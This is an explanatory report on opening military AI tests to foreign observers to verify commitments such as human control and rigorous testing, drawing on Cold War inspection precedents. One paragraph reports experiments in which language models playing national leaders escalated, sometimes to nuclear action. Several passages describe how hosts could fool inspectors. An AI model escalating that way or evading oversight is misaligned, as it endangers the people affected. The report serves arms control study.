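# Opening military AI tests to outside observers as a way to verify commitments

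## What it means to open military AI testing to outsiders

Opening military AI tests to outside observers is a proposed way for a state to back up its promises about how it uses artificial intelligence in war. The host state, which owns the system, admits a team from another government, an international body or an independent institution. The visitors may watch a trial, read the procedures and records behind it, or run a test jointly with the host's engineers. Most of the promises they might want to check concern the quality of testing or the role of human judgement. For example, a state may say that it tests its systems rigorously before fielding them, or that a person authorises every attack.

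Such statements are very hard to check from outside. Older arms control treaties relied on physical measurement. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had the same first stage although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. No detector can do the same for an AI model, whose behaviour depends on its code and its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. CSET's *AI Verification*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds few practical verification mechanisms and addresses only the narrower question of whether a machine such as a drone contains AI and which functions that AI could command. Regan and Davidovic (2023) point out in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled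 weapons* that even a good answer goes out of date because the technology changes so fast.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest a way around part of the difficulty in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security. A foreign state can see what a drone does even though it cannot read the drone's programming from outside. They had in mind encounters at sea and in the air, but the same reasoning makes tests interesting to outsiders, because in a test a military deliberately provokes a system's behaviour and measures it.

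### Systems, tests and ranges

Military AI includes far more than armed robots. *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, an article by Vergun for the US Defense Department's news service, also lists intelligence analysis, payroll and recruitment. The promises that matter most to other states concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action; decision-support software, which suggests targets or ranks threats for an officer to act on; and command systems, which gather reports from many sensors and pass orders to units. Militaries already use some of these systems in war. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) cites reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine and of Israel using AI for targeting in Gaza.

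Observers can see what a drone does by watching it fly, but a targeting program displays recommendations, and their effect depends on how an officer responds, perhaps while tired and with forty more waiting. Regan and Davidovic note that even where a human makes the final decision, the machine's earlier outputs can shape that person's understanding of the situation. An observer who wants to know whether a human is in control therefore has to watch the people as well as the software.

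In test and evaluation, a military runs trials of a system and analyzes the results to find out what the system does and whether it is fit for use. Many sources add verification and validation and call the whole process TEVV. In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification serves the user's needs. In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps a commitment. From here on, this report uses the word only in the arms control sense.

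A developmental test takes place while engineers are still building the system. It is used to find faults and, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of US Air Force testing, to check whether the system complies with its contract and meets its key performance targets. An operational test measures whether representative users can accomplish a mission with the system in its planned environment. For example, a drone that recognises tanks might have to find nine in ten at a stated distance in a developmental test. In an operational test, an ordinary crew would use it in dust and radio jamming, against an opponent who has covered the tanks with nets. A drone that easily passed the first test may well fail the second.

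AI makes both kinds of test harder to interpret. Regan and Davidovic say that the range of scenarios testers would have to cover is immense, if not infinite, and that testers must repeat part of the work when a system moves to a new environment. A result therefore applies only to one configuration (the exact combination of hardware, software version, model weights and settings) and to stated operating conditions (the terrain, weather, targets, interference and tasks for which the military declares the system fit). Software is also easy to modify, so an outsider can hardly be sure which model a piece of equipment is running, a problem *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) raises.

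Much of the physical testing happens on test ranges, which are areas of land, sea or air where a military can fire weapons and crash vehicles at low risk to anyone else. A range typically has closed airspace or water, targets, radars and cameras that track every moving object, and receivers that collect data from the system being tested. It often has jammers and mock air defences too. The National Academies' *Key Challenges for Effective Testing and Evaluation Across Department of Defense Ranges* (2021) describes American ranges as spread across the globe and their tests as based on real threats, tasks and environments.

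Some military test ranges already admit one kind of outsider, private companies. In August 2026 the US Army announced that it was opening four ranges at home and one abroad to private industry, according to Military Times' *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026). At Camp Grayling in Michigan, companies can test drones and counter-drone systems under electronic warfare conditions modelled on those in Ukraine, and they can request access without an existing government partnership. The Army says it wants to speed up development and testing. A foreign team would visit the same kind of site, but its purpose would be to judge the host.

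### Between confidence-building and verification

A visit to a test range does not fit perfectly into either of the two categories diplomats have for such arrangements. One is the confidence-building measure, a step such as announcing an exercise or exchanging information that reduces mistrust between states without necessarily limiting any weapon. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, dates the concept's entry into diplomatic language to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntary notification and observation of major military activities. Washington and Moscow had already used such measures before then, setting up their hotline in 1963 and agreeing on rules for naval encounters in 1972.

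Verification requires more, because it ends in a judgement on whether a state has complied. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on verifiability, meaning how well states can tell whether others are complying.

The terms of a visit determine whether it is a confidence-building measure or verification. It is a confidence-building measure if the host picks the day, the system and the viewing platform, and the visitors only receive a briefing. It is verification, or something close to it, if a prior agreement lets the visitors choose which item to see and requires them to report whether it meets a stated standard. European practice moved toward verification. By Puscas's account, the Stockholm Document of 1986 introduced verifiable measures, and the Vienna Document of 1990 covered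 on-site inspections. In 2013, a UN expert group on outer space also listed expert visits to launch sites and demonstrations of rocket technology. The UN's repository of military confidence-building measures includes invitations to observe demonstrations of new weapons, under the heading of observation and verification.

Hosts rarely show everything. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of an earlier workshop with the same title as Puscas's study, observes that states are reluctant to reveal the full scope of their military capabilities even where they accept verification. The usual compromise is managed access, in which hosts and visitors negotiate limits on what visitors may see while still letting them answer the question they came with. Badly drawn limits produce false assurance, where visitors gain confidence from a visit that a non-compliant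 host would also have passed. For example, a host could demonstrate a single flawless drone flight whether or not it was complying.

### What states have promised

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023, is the broadest text that a visiting team could hold a host to. Vergun reports that forty-seven states had endorsed it by that November, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, puts the number at sixty. It has no legal force, and its ten measures are all worded as things states "should" do.

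The ninth measure calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI, within each system's well-defined uses and across its whole life cycle. If a system keeps learning after deployment, states should ensure, for example by monitoring it, that its critical safety features have not degraded. Under the tenth measure, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A visiting team could watch a shutdown command work, but would find it harder to judge whether testing was "appropriate" and "rigorous", because the Declaration sets no threshold for either.

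The Declaration says that senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications. It also says that people who use or approve the use of a system should have enough training to make informed judgements and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. None of its ten measures says that a human must authorise each attack, so a state that promises this is going beyond the Declaration. The Declaration doesn't provide for outside inspection either. Its sixth measure calls for AI development to be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", which means each state's own people.

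The language on nuclear weapons is firmer, and fewer states have adopted it. Horowitz lists the United States, China, Britain and France as nuclear powers that have publicly ruled out a role for AI in their key decisions about nuclear weapons. Russia is not on the list. The three Western states set out their position in a July 2022 working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

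Keeping AI out of key decisions and keeping humans in control are different commitments, though people often confuse them. If software sifts early-warning data and alerts a president that missiles are on the way, a human still controls the launch, but the software has played a part in the decision. Horowitz and Scharre think that cheating on a pledge of human control over launches would do the other signatories relatively little harm, since most states would presumably sign only if the pledge already matched their own practice. If they are right, states can accept an unverified promise of human control more easily than an unverified promise about testing.

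### From published procedures to foreign visitors

Interest in having states show each other their military AI testing grew out of a worry that they would skip it. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), Imbrie and Kania warned that military powers might rush to deploy unsafe, untested or unreliable AI in search of an advantage. Horowitz and Scharre described how this could happen. Because testing takes time, a military that believes its rival is about to field a new system may cut its own trials short to avoid falling behind. The rival then notices or suspects this and does the same. Horowitz and Scharre call the outcome a "race to the bottom" on safety, and fear alone can start it even if neither side was cutting corners at first.

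Horowitz and Scharre rely mostly on analogies to argue that competition could lead militaries to skip AI tests. They cite the competitive pressure behind accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots, and the possibly hurried introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany diverted money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. They offer no case of a military that skipped AI tests because of a rival, and they concede that armed forces have strong bureaucratic interests in equipment that works. The danger is plausible, but its size is unknown. Horowitz and Scharre expect the pressure to peak just before and during wars, which is also when a host country is least likely to want foreigners on its test ranges.

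Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that Cold War confidence-building measures could serve as a model for AI if states adapted them. Horowitz and Scharre then made specific suggestions about testing:

- National leaders could stress in public the importance of strong testing requirements. Such statements would carry more weight alongside major investments in test institutions and processes.
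- States could publish how they test military AI without revealing technical details of particular systems. The model is American policy on legal reviews of new weapons: the US military promotes the practice and keeps the individual reviews to itself.
- States could promote international standards for what counts as effective testing. Horowitz and Scharre describe these as "not enforceable or verifiable", but useful as a focal point for like-minded countries.

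Some guidance on testing military AI is already public. The US Defense Department has a guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems, dated September 2025 and available from Defense Acquisition University (2026). American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, meeting unofficially, completed CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), and CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* recommends internationally accepted benchmarks for AI in national security. Governments seem comfortable with publication. State delegates surveyed by Puscas at a workshop in May 2024 rated voluntary publication of best practices and lessons from AI testing 3.5 out of 4 for political acceptability and 3.2 for expected impact. Her list of possible measures for AI did not include visits to tests, although her review of precedents included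 visits to space launch sites.

Horowitz and Scharre expected publication to find American support more easily than "more intrusive measures" would, and they did not propose visits. The idea of admitting foreign personnel to AI tests has no clear inventor. "Inspections and observers" was one of the four standard kinds of confidence-building measure that Horowitz and Scharre took from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, and CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* suggested that discussion of testing could extend to meetings between militaries. In May 2023, Regan and Davidovic offered an early explicit version for AI weapons, writing that states might, over time, let outside parties observe a system in operation without disclosing its algorithms. The suggestion takes up one sentence near the end of their list of measures, and they do not mention test ranges.

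*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) proposed private red-teaming exercises between states, in which participants try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model and see directly how it responds. The paper argued that without empirical testing states could bluff about their AI, but warned that such exercises give only a partial view of what a model can do. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) suggested demonstrating new AI-equipped weapons to other states. Inviting a foreign team to watch an AI system being tested on a range combines these suggestions with the older custom of inviting observers.

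Opening a test to outsiders goes much further than publishing guidance on testing. A foreign officer who reads the American guidebook learns how testers are supposed to work, but cannot tell whether they worked that way on a particular drone. At a test range, the same officer sees one system, in one configuration, succeed or fail. The officer may also notice things the host did not mean to reveal, such as the distance at which the drone picks up a target or the kind of jamming that makes it turn back. In the comparison with legal reviews, the host would be sharing something much closer to the review itself.

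### Reassurance and the pressure to skip tests

Access of this kind could reassure other states about the host's intentions. A neighbour that has seen a drone wait for a human order before firing has less reason to treat the drone's deployment as preparation for a surprise attack. That matters because militaries, according to CSET's article, tend to judge each other by worst-case possibilities. Access could also weaken the race to the bottom, because a state that has seen its rival spend months on trials may feel able to spend months on its own.

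These aims call for different evidence. Careful testing is little evidence of a state's intentions, because an aggressor also wants its weapons to work, and a peaceful state may test badly because it is poor or in a hurry. A visit can even serve one aim while undermining the other. Visitors who watch a thorough and successful trial of an autonomous weapon can worry less about accidents, but they also learn that the host has a weapon that works.

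Whether access relieves the pressure to skip tests depends on what a state would do once it felt reassured. If each side prefers to test fully as long as the other does too, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each would skip tests only out of fear that the other will, and credible evidence can remove that fear. But if one side would rather deploy first whatever its rival does, evidence that the rival is still testing only shows it how large a lead it could gain. Horowitz and Scharre's argument fits the first situation, since the states in it hurry because they fear that others will deploy first, but it may not fit every rivalry.

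Imbrie and Kania, and later Horowitz and Scharre, warn that cooperation on testing could also help rivals field more reliable and therefore more effective weapons. They say each state has to weigh this risk against the danger of facing unreliable ones. The objection applies much less to visits meant only to reassure, because observers don't learn how to build a better drone by seeing who gives the order to fire.

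## Deciding which claims a visit can check

Hosts and visitors have to agree on which promise a visit should check before they negotiate anything else. A team that watches a drone hold its fire, for example, learns nothing about whether the host tests its other weapons. Promises about military AI fall into five kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What visitors could observe | What would remain hidden |
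|---|---|---|---|
| A testing process exists and the military follows it | Every autonomous weapon passes an operational test before fielding | Procedures, test plans, fault records, testers at work | Systems that skipped the process; records that the host wrote for the visit |
| A system performs at a stated level in stated operating conditions | A drone finds nine in ten tanks at two kilometres in dust | Hits, misses and false alarms against targets that the visitors placed | Performance in other terrain or weather, or against tricks nobody tried |
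| A system observes a constraint | A drone never fires without an order and stops on command | Whether it holds fire and stops when testers try to provoke a violation | Behaviour in situations nobody tried, or under other settings |
| A system lacks a capability or mode | A drone cannot select and attack targets by itself | Missing hardware, such as a chip or a cable to the weapon | Dormant software, or a mode the host could load later |
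| The military does not use AI in some function | No AI takes part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Written procedures, an exercise, crews on bombers and submarines | Undeclared software, including software that shapes the warnings leaders receive |

A single government statement often makes more than one of these kinds of claim. A minister who says "we test our drones thoroughly and keep them under human control" is making one claim about a process and another about a constraint, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The last two kinds in the table are the hardest to check because they assert that something does not exist.

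### Why AI is hard to measure

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that trained experts could independently check readings from the neutron detectors used to distinguish Soviet missiles against objective standards. They argue that AI has no equivalent because nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal structure, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly points out that inspectors can tell civilian uranium fuel from weapons material by its enrichment, but would find no physical trace in a data centre that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation.

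Fujimoto and Benz are most pessimistic about models that would advise commanders or act for them. They cite a 2024 experiment in which five off-the-shelf language models played national decision-makers in a simulated world. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. Other researchers got similar results in 2025 with twelve newer models. These models are all old by now, but with any model, a rare choice may not come up in the runs a visitor sees. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

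They are probably right about that question, but many promises are narrower. Radar tracks, firing times and miss distances are physical measurements too, and foreign experts can check them. But there is no agreed rule for inferring from one afternoon's measurements how the system will behave in a war. Physics provides that rule for a warhead, because the host can't switch off the neutrons for the day of the inspection the way it can switch off a software mode.

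### How much a passed test proves

Without such a rule, visitors have to treat a test like any other uncertain evidence. A pass counts in the host's favour only to the extent that a cheating host would probably have failed.

Suppose a visiting team starts out thinking its host is as likely to be complying as cheating. Equipment breaks and crews make mistakes, so assume honest hosts pass the test 95% of the time. Assume also that cheaters pass 80% of the time because the test is easy to fake. Out of 100 honest hosts and 100 cheaters, 95 honest hosts and 80 cheaters would pass. Since 95 of those 175 are honest, the team's confidence in compliance should rise from 50% to only about 54% if its host passes. If cheaters passed only 20% of the time, 95 of the 115 hosts that passed would be honest, and the team's confidence should rise to about 83%.

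The general rule, which statisticians call Bayes' theorem, is easiest to apply in odds:

odds of compliance after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of honest hosts ÷ pass rate of cheaters)

The multiplier is about 1.2 for the easy test and 4.75 for the demanding one. If the two pass rates are equal, the multiplier is 1, and any confidence the visitors gain is false assurance. The visitors' final confidence also depends on their initial confidence, so a suspicious team that began at 20% would reach only 54% after watching the host pass the demanding test.

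A failure is more informative than a pass here, lowering belief from 50% to 20% in the easy test and to about 6% in the demanding one. So even the easy test may be worth running, since it would catch one cheater in five, as long as nobody treats a pass as strong evidence.

A harder test helps only if it is harder for cheaters in particular. If a trial in a sandstorm cut the honest pass rate to 30% and the cheaters' rate to 25%, a pass would again raise belief in the host's honesty to only about 55%. Repeating a test doesn't help against a cheater who passes by switching off a forbidden mode, because that cheater will pass every time.

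The pass rates are guesses about what a cheater would do, but estimating them makes the visitors describe how a cheater would get through. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification*, written for CSET, advises readers to assume that a state with enough will and resources could find some way to deceive inspectors. It borrows a more modest standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary: inspectors should detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater its benefit. Even a method that falls short of this standard can discourage cheating if the cheater is unsure of getting away with it.

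### Checking processes and performance

A host can easily show that a testing process exists, but showing that the military follows it is much harder. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper on transparency and military AI, distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own personnel understand their systems, from external transparency towards other states. Marijan thinks militaries will accept internal transparency far more readily, and doesn't expect them to share how they certify systems for new environments.

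If a host does open its records, clean ones are weak evidence, because a sham process would produce clean records too. Visitors learn more by choosing a system from the host's list, asking for the records of a test it failed and following what happened next. They can find out who recorded the fault, what the engineers changed and whether the system had to take the test again. A host could forge all of this, but doing so for every system on the list would take a lot of work. Visitors would still miss any system that the host left off the list.

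Performance is easier to check, because a drone that can't find tanks will fail during a visit unless the host rigs the trial. The host could, for instance, hide radio beacons on the targets or have a pilot secretly steer the drone. Visitors can make both tricks harder by placing their own targets at the last minute. They also need to count false alarms, because a drone could find every tank by reporting every vehicle as one.

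A test's operating conditions need as much scrutiny as its score. According to its own summary, the US Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to have demonstrated appropriate performance "under realistic conditions", a phrase that does not specify which conditions count. In Marijan's example, a reconnaissance system's trial in Ukraine is a poor guide to how it will work in a desert.

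A performance test also shows only the least a system can do. The host may have set the drone to fly slower or see less far than it can, to avoid giving away its best performance. The test can therefore support a claim that the drone finds at least nine tanks in ten, but not a claim that it can do no better.

### Behaviour, code and missing capabilities

A test range is a good place to check constraints because testers can try to break them. They can show the drone a target and withhold the order to fire, cut the radio link during an approach, or send the stop command at the worst moment. Visitors don't need to read any code to see whether the drone fires.

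Reading the code would in principle reveal more, but Mittelsteadt argues that it rarely would in practice, because armed forces guard their software closely, the programs are long, and machine learning produces parts that even talented engineers can't decipher. An algorithm also gives no visible sign that it is running, so an inspector looking at a machine can't tell whether a human or an AI is controlling it.

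Observers can check a weapon's behaviour only in the situations that are tested. A hundred test runs without an unauthorised shot would not prove that a drone never fires without an order, though one such shot would disprove it. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, therefore proposes using evidence from combat. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands, and the weapon would separately record when it fired. The state would keep these recordings and give an international body only short codes computed from them, which would no longer match if anyone altered a recording. Months later, the body would pick attacks, at random or on suspicion, and ask for the recordings. Altmann concedes that researchers still need to study how states might cheat, and that states may not agree to hand over the recordings.

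Showing that a system lacks a capability is harder still. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence of different kinds to prove it lacks one. This asymmetry is extreme for military AI because a capable system can easily behave like an incapable one. A drone that could attack on its own looks just like a remotely controlled drone while it waits for orders. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that lethal autonomy may be just a setting on a drone that humans otherwise steer. Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously, because the host could load different software soon after the inspectors leave.

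Inspectors can more easily confirm that a capability is absent if it would leave physical evidence. Altmann observes that a ban on all armed drones would be much easier to verify, because bomb bays, weapon mounts and machine guns are visible from outside. But about 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann doesn't expect them to give up these weapons.

Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors in other fields check that a state isn't doing something forbidden. They verify what the state has declared, search separately for things it left out, and track a scarce input that the forbidden activity would need. For AI in large data centres, that input can be computing power. Tracking it helps much less with weapons, since, as Kallenborn points out, hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled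 weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

Kallenborn would look for signs of autonomy in combat instead. A drone may react faster than a human could, or hundreds of drones may adapt to events together when no plausible number of operators could be steering them. Investigators may recover a wreck that has no means of receiving remote commands. These signs vary in strength, since drones that follow a programmed GPS route can also arrive in large numbers without individual operators, and few people object to that kind of autonomy.

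### Looking for AI inside a machine

Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* offers the most detailed method for checking what AI can control inside a weapon. Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors need to see only the subsystems relevant to a commitment. A drone, for example, has subsystems for navigation, sensing, targeting, firing and other functions. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to see all of a machine's software, since forbidden AI could be hidden in any part they missed.

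The host and the inspectors first divide the drone into two kinds of zone. Quarantine zones stay closed, and the inspectors assume that they contain AI. Verification zones are open, and include every subsystem that AI must not control. To check that a drone can't use force without a human, the inspectors can leave the fuel system closed, but they open the subsystem that releases weapons, look for AI inside it and trace where its instructions come from. If an instruction can arrive from a closed zone, an AI might be sending it, and the drone fails. If every instruction comes from an open zone without AI and leads back to a human, the drone passes.

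This approach avoids much of the difficulty of proving an absence, because inspectors only have to show that no AI can control the trigger, not that the drone contains no AI. Engineers can make this easier to show by leaving the zones physically unconnected, or by sending all instructions between them through a checkpoint, a short filtering program simple enough for an inspector to understand. A checkpoint could let a navigation AI pass on target coordinates but block it from giving the order to fire.

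Mittelsteadt also suggests a less intrusive first check, in which inspectors look only for AI chips, the specialised processors that run AI programs quickly. Kallenborn regards the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, but Mittelsteadt warns that ordinary processors can also run AI and may be fast enough for small drones. The warning seems right for cheap drones, which militaries now use in enormous numbers. The chip test makes more sense for large, expensive aircraft that have to react quickly.

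Few existing weapons have subsystems that separate neatly enough for these zones, so Mittelsteadt expects states to introduce the design gradually in new weapons. Opening part of a weapon's software also creates a cybersecurity risk. Tracing an order back to a human shows only that someone approved it, so an officer who approves every target the software recommends without looking would pass the inspection.

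### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch

A visit probably can't check a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because the promise covers a whole organisation and no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners search its command system. Some states also have more reason to cheat than others. Horowitz and Scharre explain that a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly worked partly like this. Such a state might refuse to promise human control, or promise it and cheat.

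They also propose that states promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed, recoverable aircraft or submarines, which outsiders could check more easily. As far as they knew in 2021, no state had deployed such a craft, although Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A visitor can see whether a bomber has a cockpit and a crew, which is useful evidence of human control over the aircraft. But the visitor can't learn from this anything about the software that helped leaders decide to send it.

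### Turning "appropriate human judgment" into a testable claim

Many official promises are too vague to fail a test. For example, the January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write that phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

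According to an article in War on the Rocks, this means that humans exercise their judgment when they authorise force before deploying the weapon, and the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. A foreign reader might instead take it to mean that a human approves each shot. Other phrases are ambiguous too. Just Security lists "meaningful human control" and "effective human control" as alternatives, but the Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* records disagreement over what the first requires. Lawyers dispute whether it applies to the whole weapon, to the selection and engagement of targets, or to each attack. It is also unclear whether a chance to override the machine is enough, or whether a human must approve the target and fire.

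A testable claim has to settle these points. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, provides a useful checklist in a study with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which breaks human control down into who, what, when and how. For an armed drone, the result might read as follows:

> In the declared configuration, the drone releases a weapon only if a trained operator has seen the target on live video and approved that particular target within the past 60 seconds. If the operator sends a stop command or the radio link fails, the drone cancels the attack within two seconds. Both rules apply by day and night, over open ground, with or without jamming.

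The visitors can now design a trial that the drone could fail. They can withhold approval, swap the approved target for another vehicle, let the 60 seconds run out or jam the link. One release without a valid approval would disprove the claim.

If the host took the *War on the Rocks* view, it would make a different promise. A commander would approve an area, a type of target and a period of time, and the drone would attack nothing outside those limits. Visitors could test that too by placing forbidden targets just beyond the boundary. No trial can show which promise is "appropriate", so the states have to agree on that beforehand.

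Both versions also leave out how good the operator's judgment is. The host could add a claim about the operator and the software together, for example that operators reject at least nine in ten of the wrong targets that testers slip into the recommendations. Visitors would then need to watch ordinary crews under time pressure, since a hand-picked crew with plenty of time would probably do well even if the host's regular crews would not.

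Hosts have a reason to resist such precise wording, because it can reveal a system's weaknesses. An enemy who read the drone claim would learn that jamming the radio link will call off the attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats it as an open question whether states can turn arms control commitments into technically checkable rules and verify them without revealing other facts about a system.

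## What earlier visits to weapons test sites achieved

At the end of the Cold War, Soviet and American scientists visited some of each other's most secret weapons sites, although neither government trusted the other much. Some of these visits helped end long disputes, while others left the visitors more suspicious. The results depended partly on how much access the hosts gave, and partly on whether the visitors had something to measure and a baseline to compare it with.

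### Measuring each other's nuclear explosions

President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Some senators worried that the United States could not measure Soviet explosions well enough from abroad. *The Politics of Verification* (1993) is the main source for the technical details of this dispute. It was written by van der Vink and Paine, who were sharp critics of American policy on nuclear testing.

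Seismic stations around the world picked up every large Soviet test. Analysts estimated the yield from the strength of the seismic waves, using a formula fitted to earlier explosions of known size. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Waves lose less strength under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so the formula made Soviet bombs look bigger than they were. The same formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton device that the United States exploded in Alaska in 1965.

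Analysts could work out the right correction by recording Soviet explosions of known yield. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, which the United States kept putting off. In 1977 American reviewers recommended a correction about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to make sure they did not underestimate a Soviet test. The Reagan administration later repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. According to van der Vink and Paine, the readings from every Soviet test fell within the scatter expected if Moscow was complying.

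American officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two. This meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or less, and the same chance of registering above 600. A state that cheats can't choose the direction of the error. Analysts could also reduce random error by combining several independent kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor F is:

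F = K^(1/√Z)

Combining two methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.6, and combining three narrows this to about 1.5.

President Reagan wanted to use a different method, CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and engineers estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The method only works with the host's help, because an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

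In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try out their verification methods on real explosions, in what became the Joint Verification Experiment. Each side would measure one or two tests of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows American airmen tying down 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Soviets even invited the Americans to use their own drilling rig there.

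Scientists from both countries measured the first explosion, in Nevada on 17 August 1988. It cost $25 million and, according to an American official, served only to demonstrate the monitoring equipment. The White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiment was meant to make it easier to agree on verification. The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

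The Nevada demonstration embarrassed the United States because its own preferred method, CORRTEX, made it appear to break the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine cite a *Washington Post* report that CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, whose method the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140. The State Department insisted that the test was within the limit, and it was probably right, because an instrument with a 30% error could easily measure a 140-kiloton explosion as 163. Visitors to an AI test could also wrongly conclude that an honest host had broken its commitments if the two sides don't agree beforehand on how much measurement error to allow.

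After the Semipalatinsk test, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, according to the Reagan Library. The two governments then negotiated new verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) credits the experiment with resolving a major compliance question. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says the experiment made ratification possible.

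Van der Vink and Paine are less impressed, arguing that verification was never the real obstacle because well-calibrated seismic stations could have done about as well. In their view, officials who opposed a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX because it could not help enforce one, since nobody can lay a cable beside a secret explosion. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw this limitation as a virtue, because time spent on CORRTEX would hold off demands for a full ban. Both accounts may be correct, as the experiment gave the Senate an answer it could accept and also kept negotiators busy with a less ambitious treaty. It could not show the yields of earlier Soviet tests, although Moscow separately gave Washington the figures for five of them.

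The experiment worked partly because each team could measure yield, a physical quantity, with its own instruments. Some claims about military AI can also be measured this way, such as how quickly a drone breaks off an attack. But a calibration at Semipalatinsk remained valid from one test to the next because the rock stayed the same, whereas a drone's software may change within weeks.

It also helped that the experiment was meant to compare methods, so neither side had to prove its compliance during it. Two militaries could do the same for AI fairly cheaply by trying out their measuring methods on retired drones to find out how often a compliant system appears to fail.

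### Telling one missile from another

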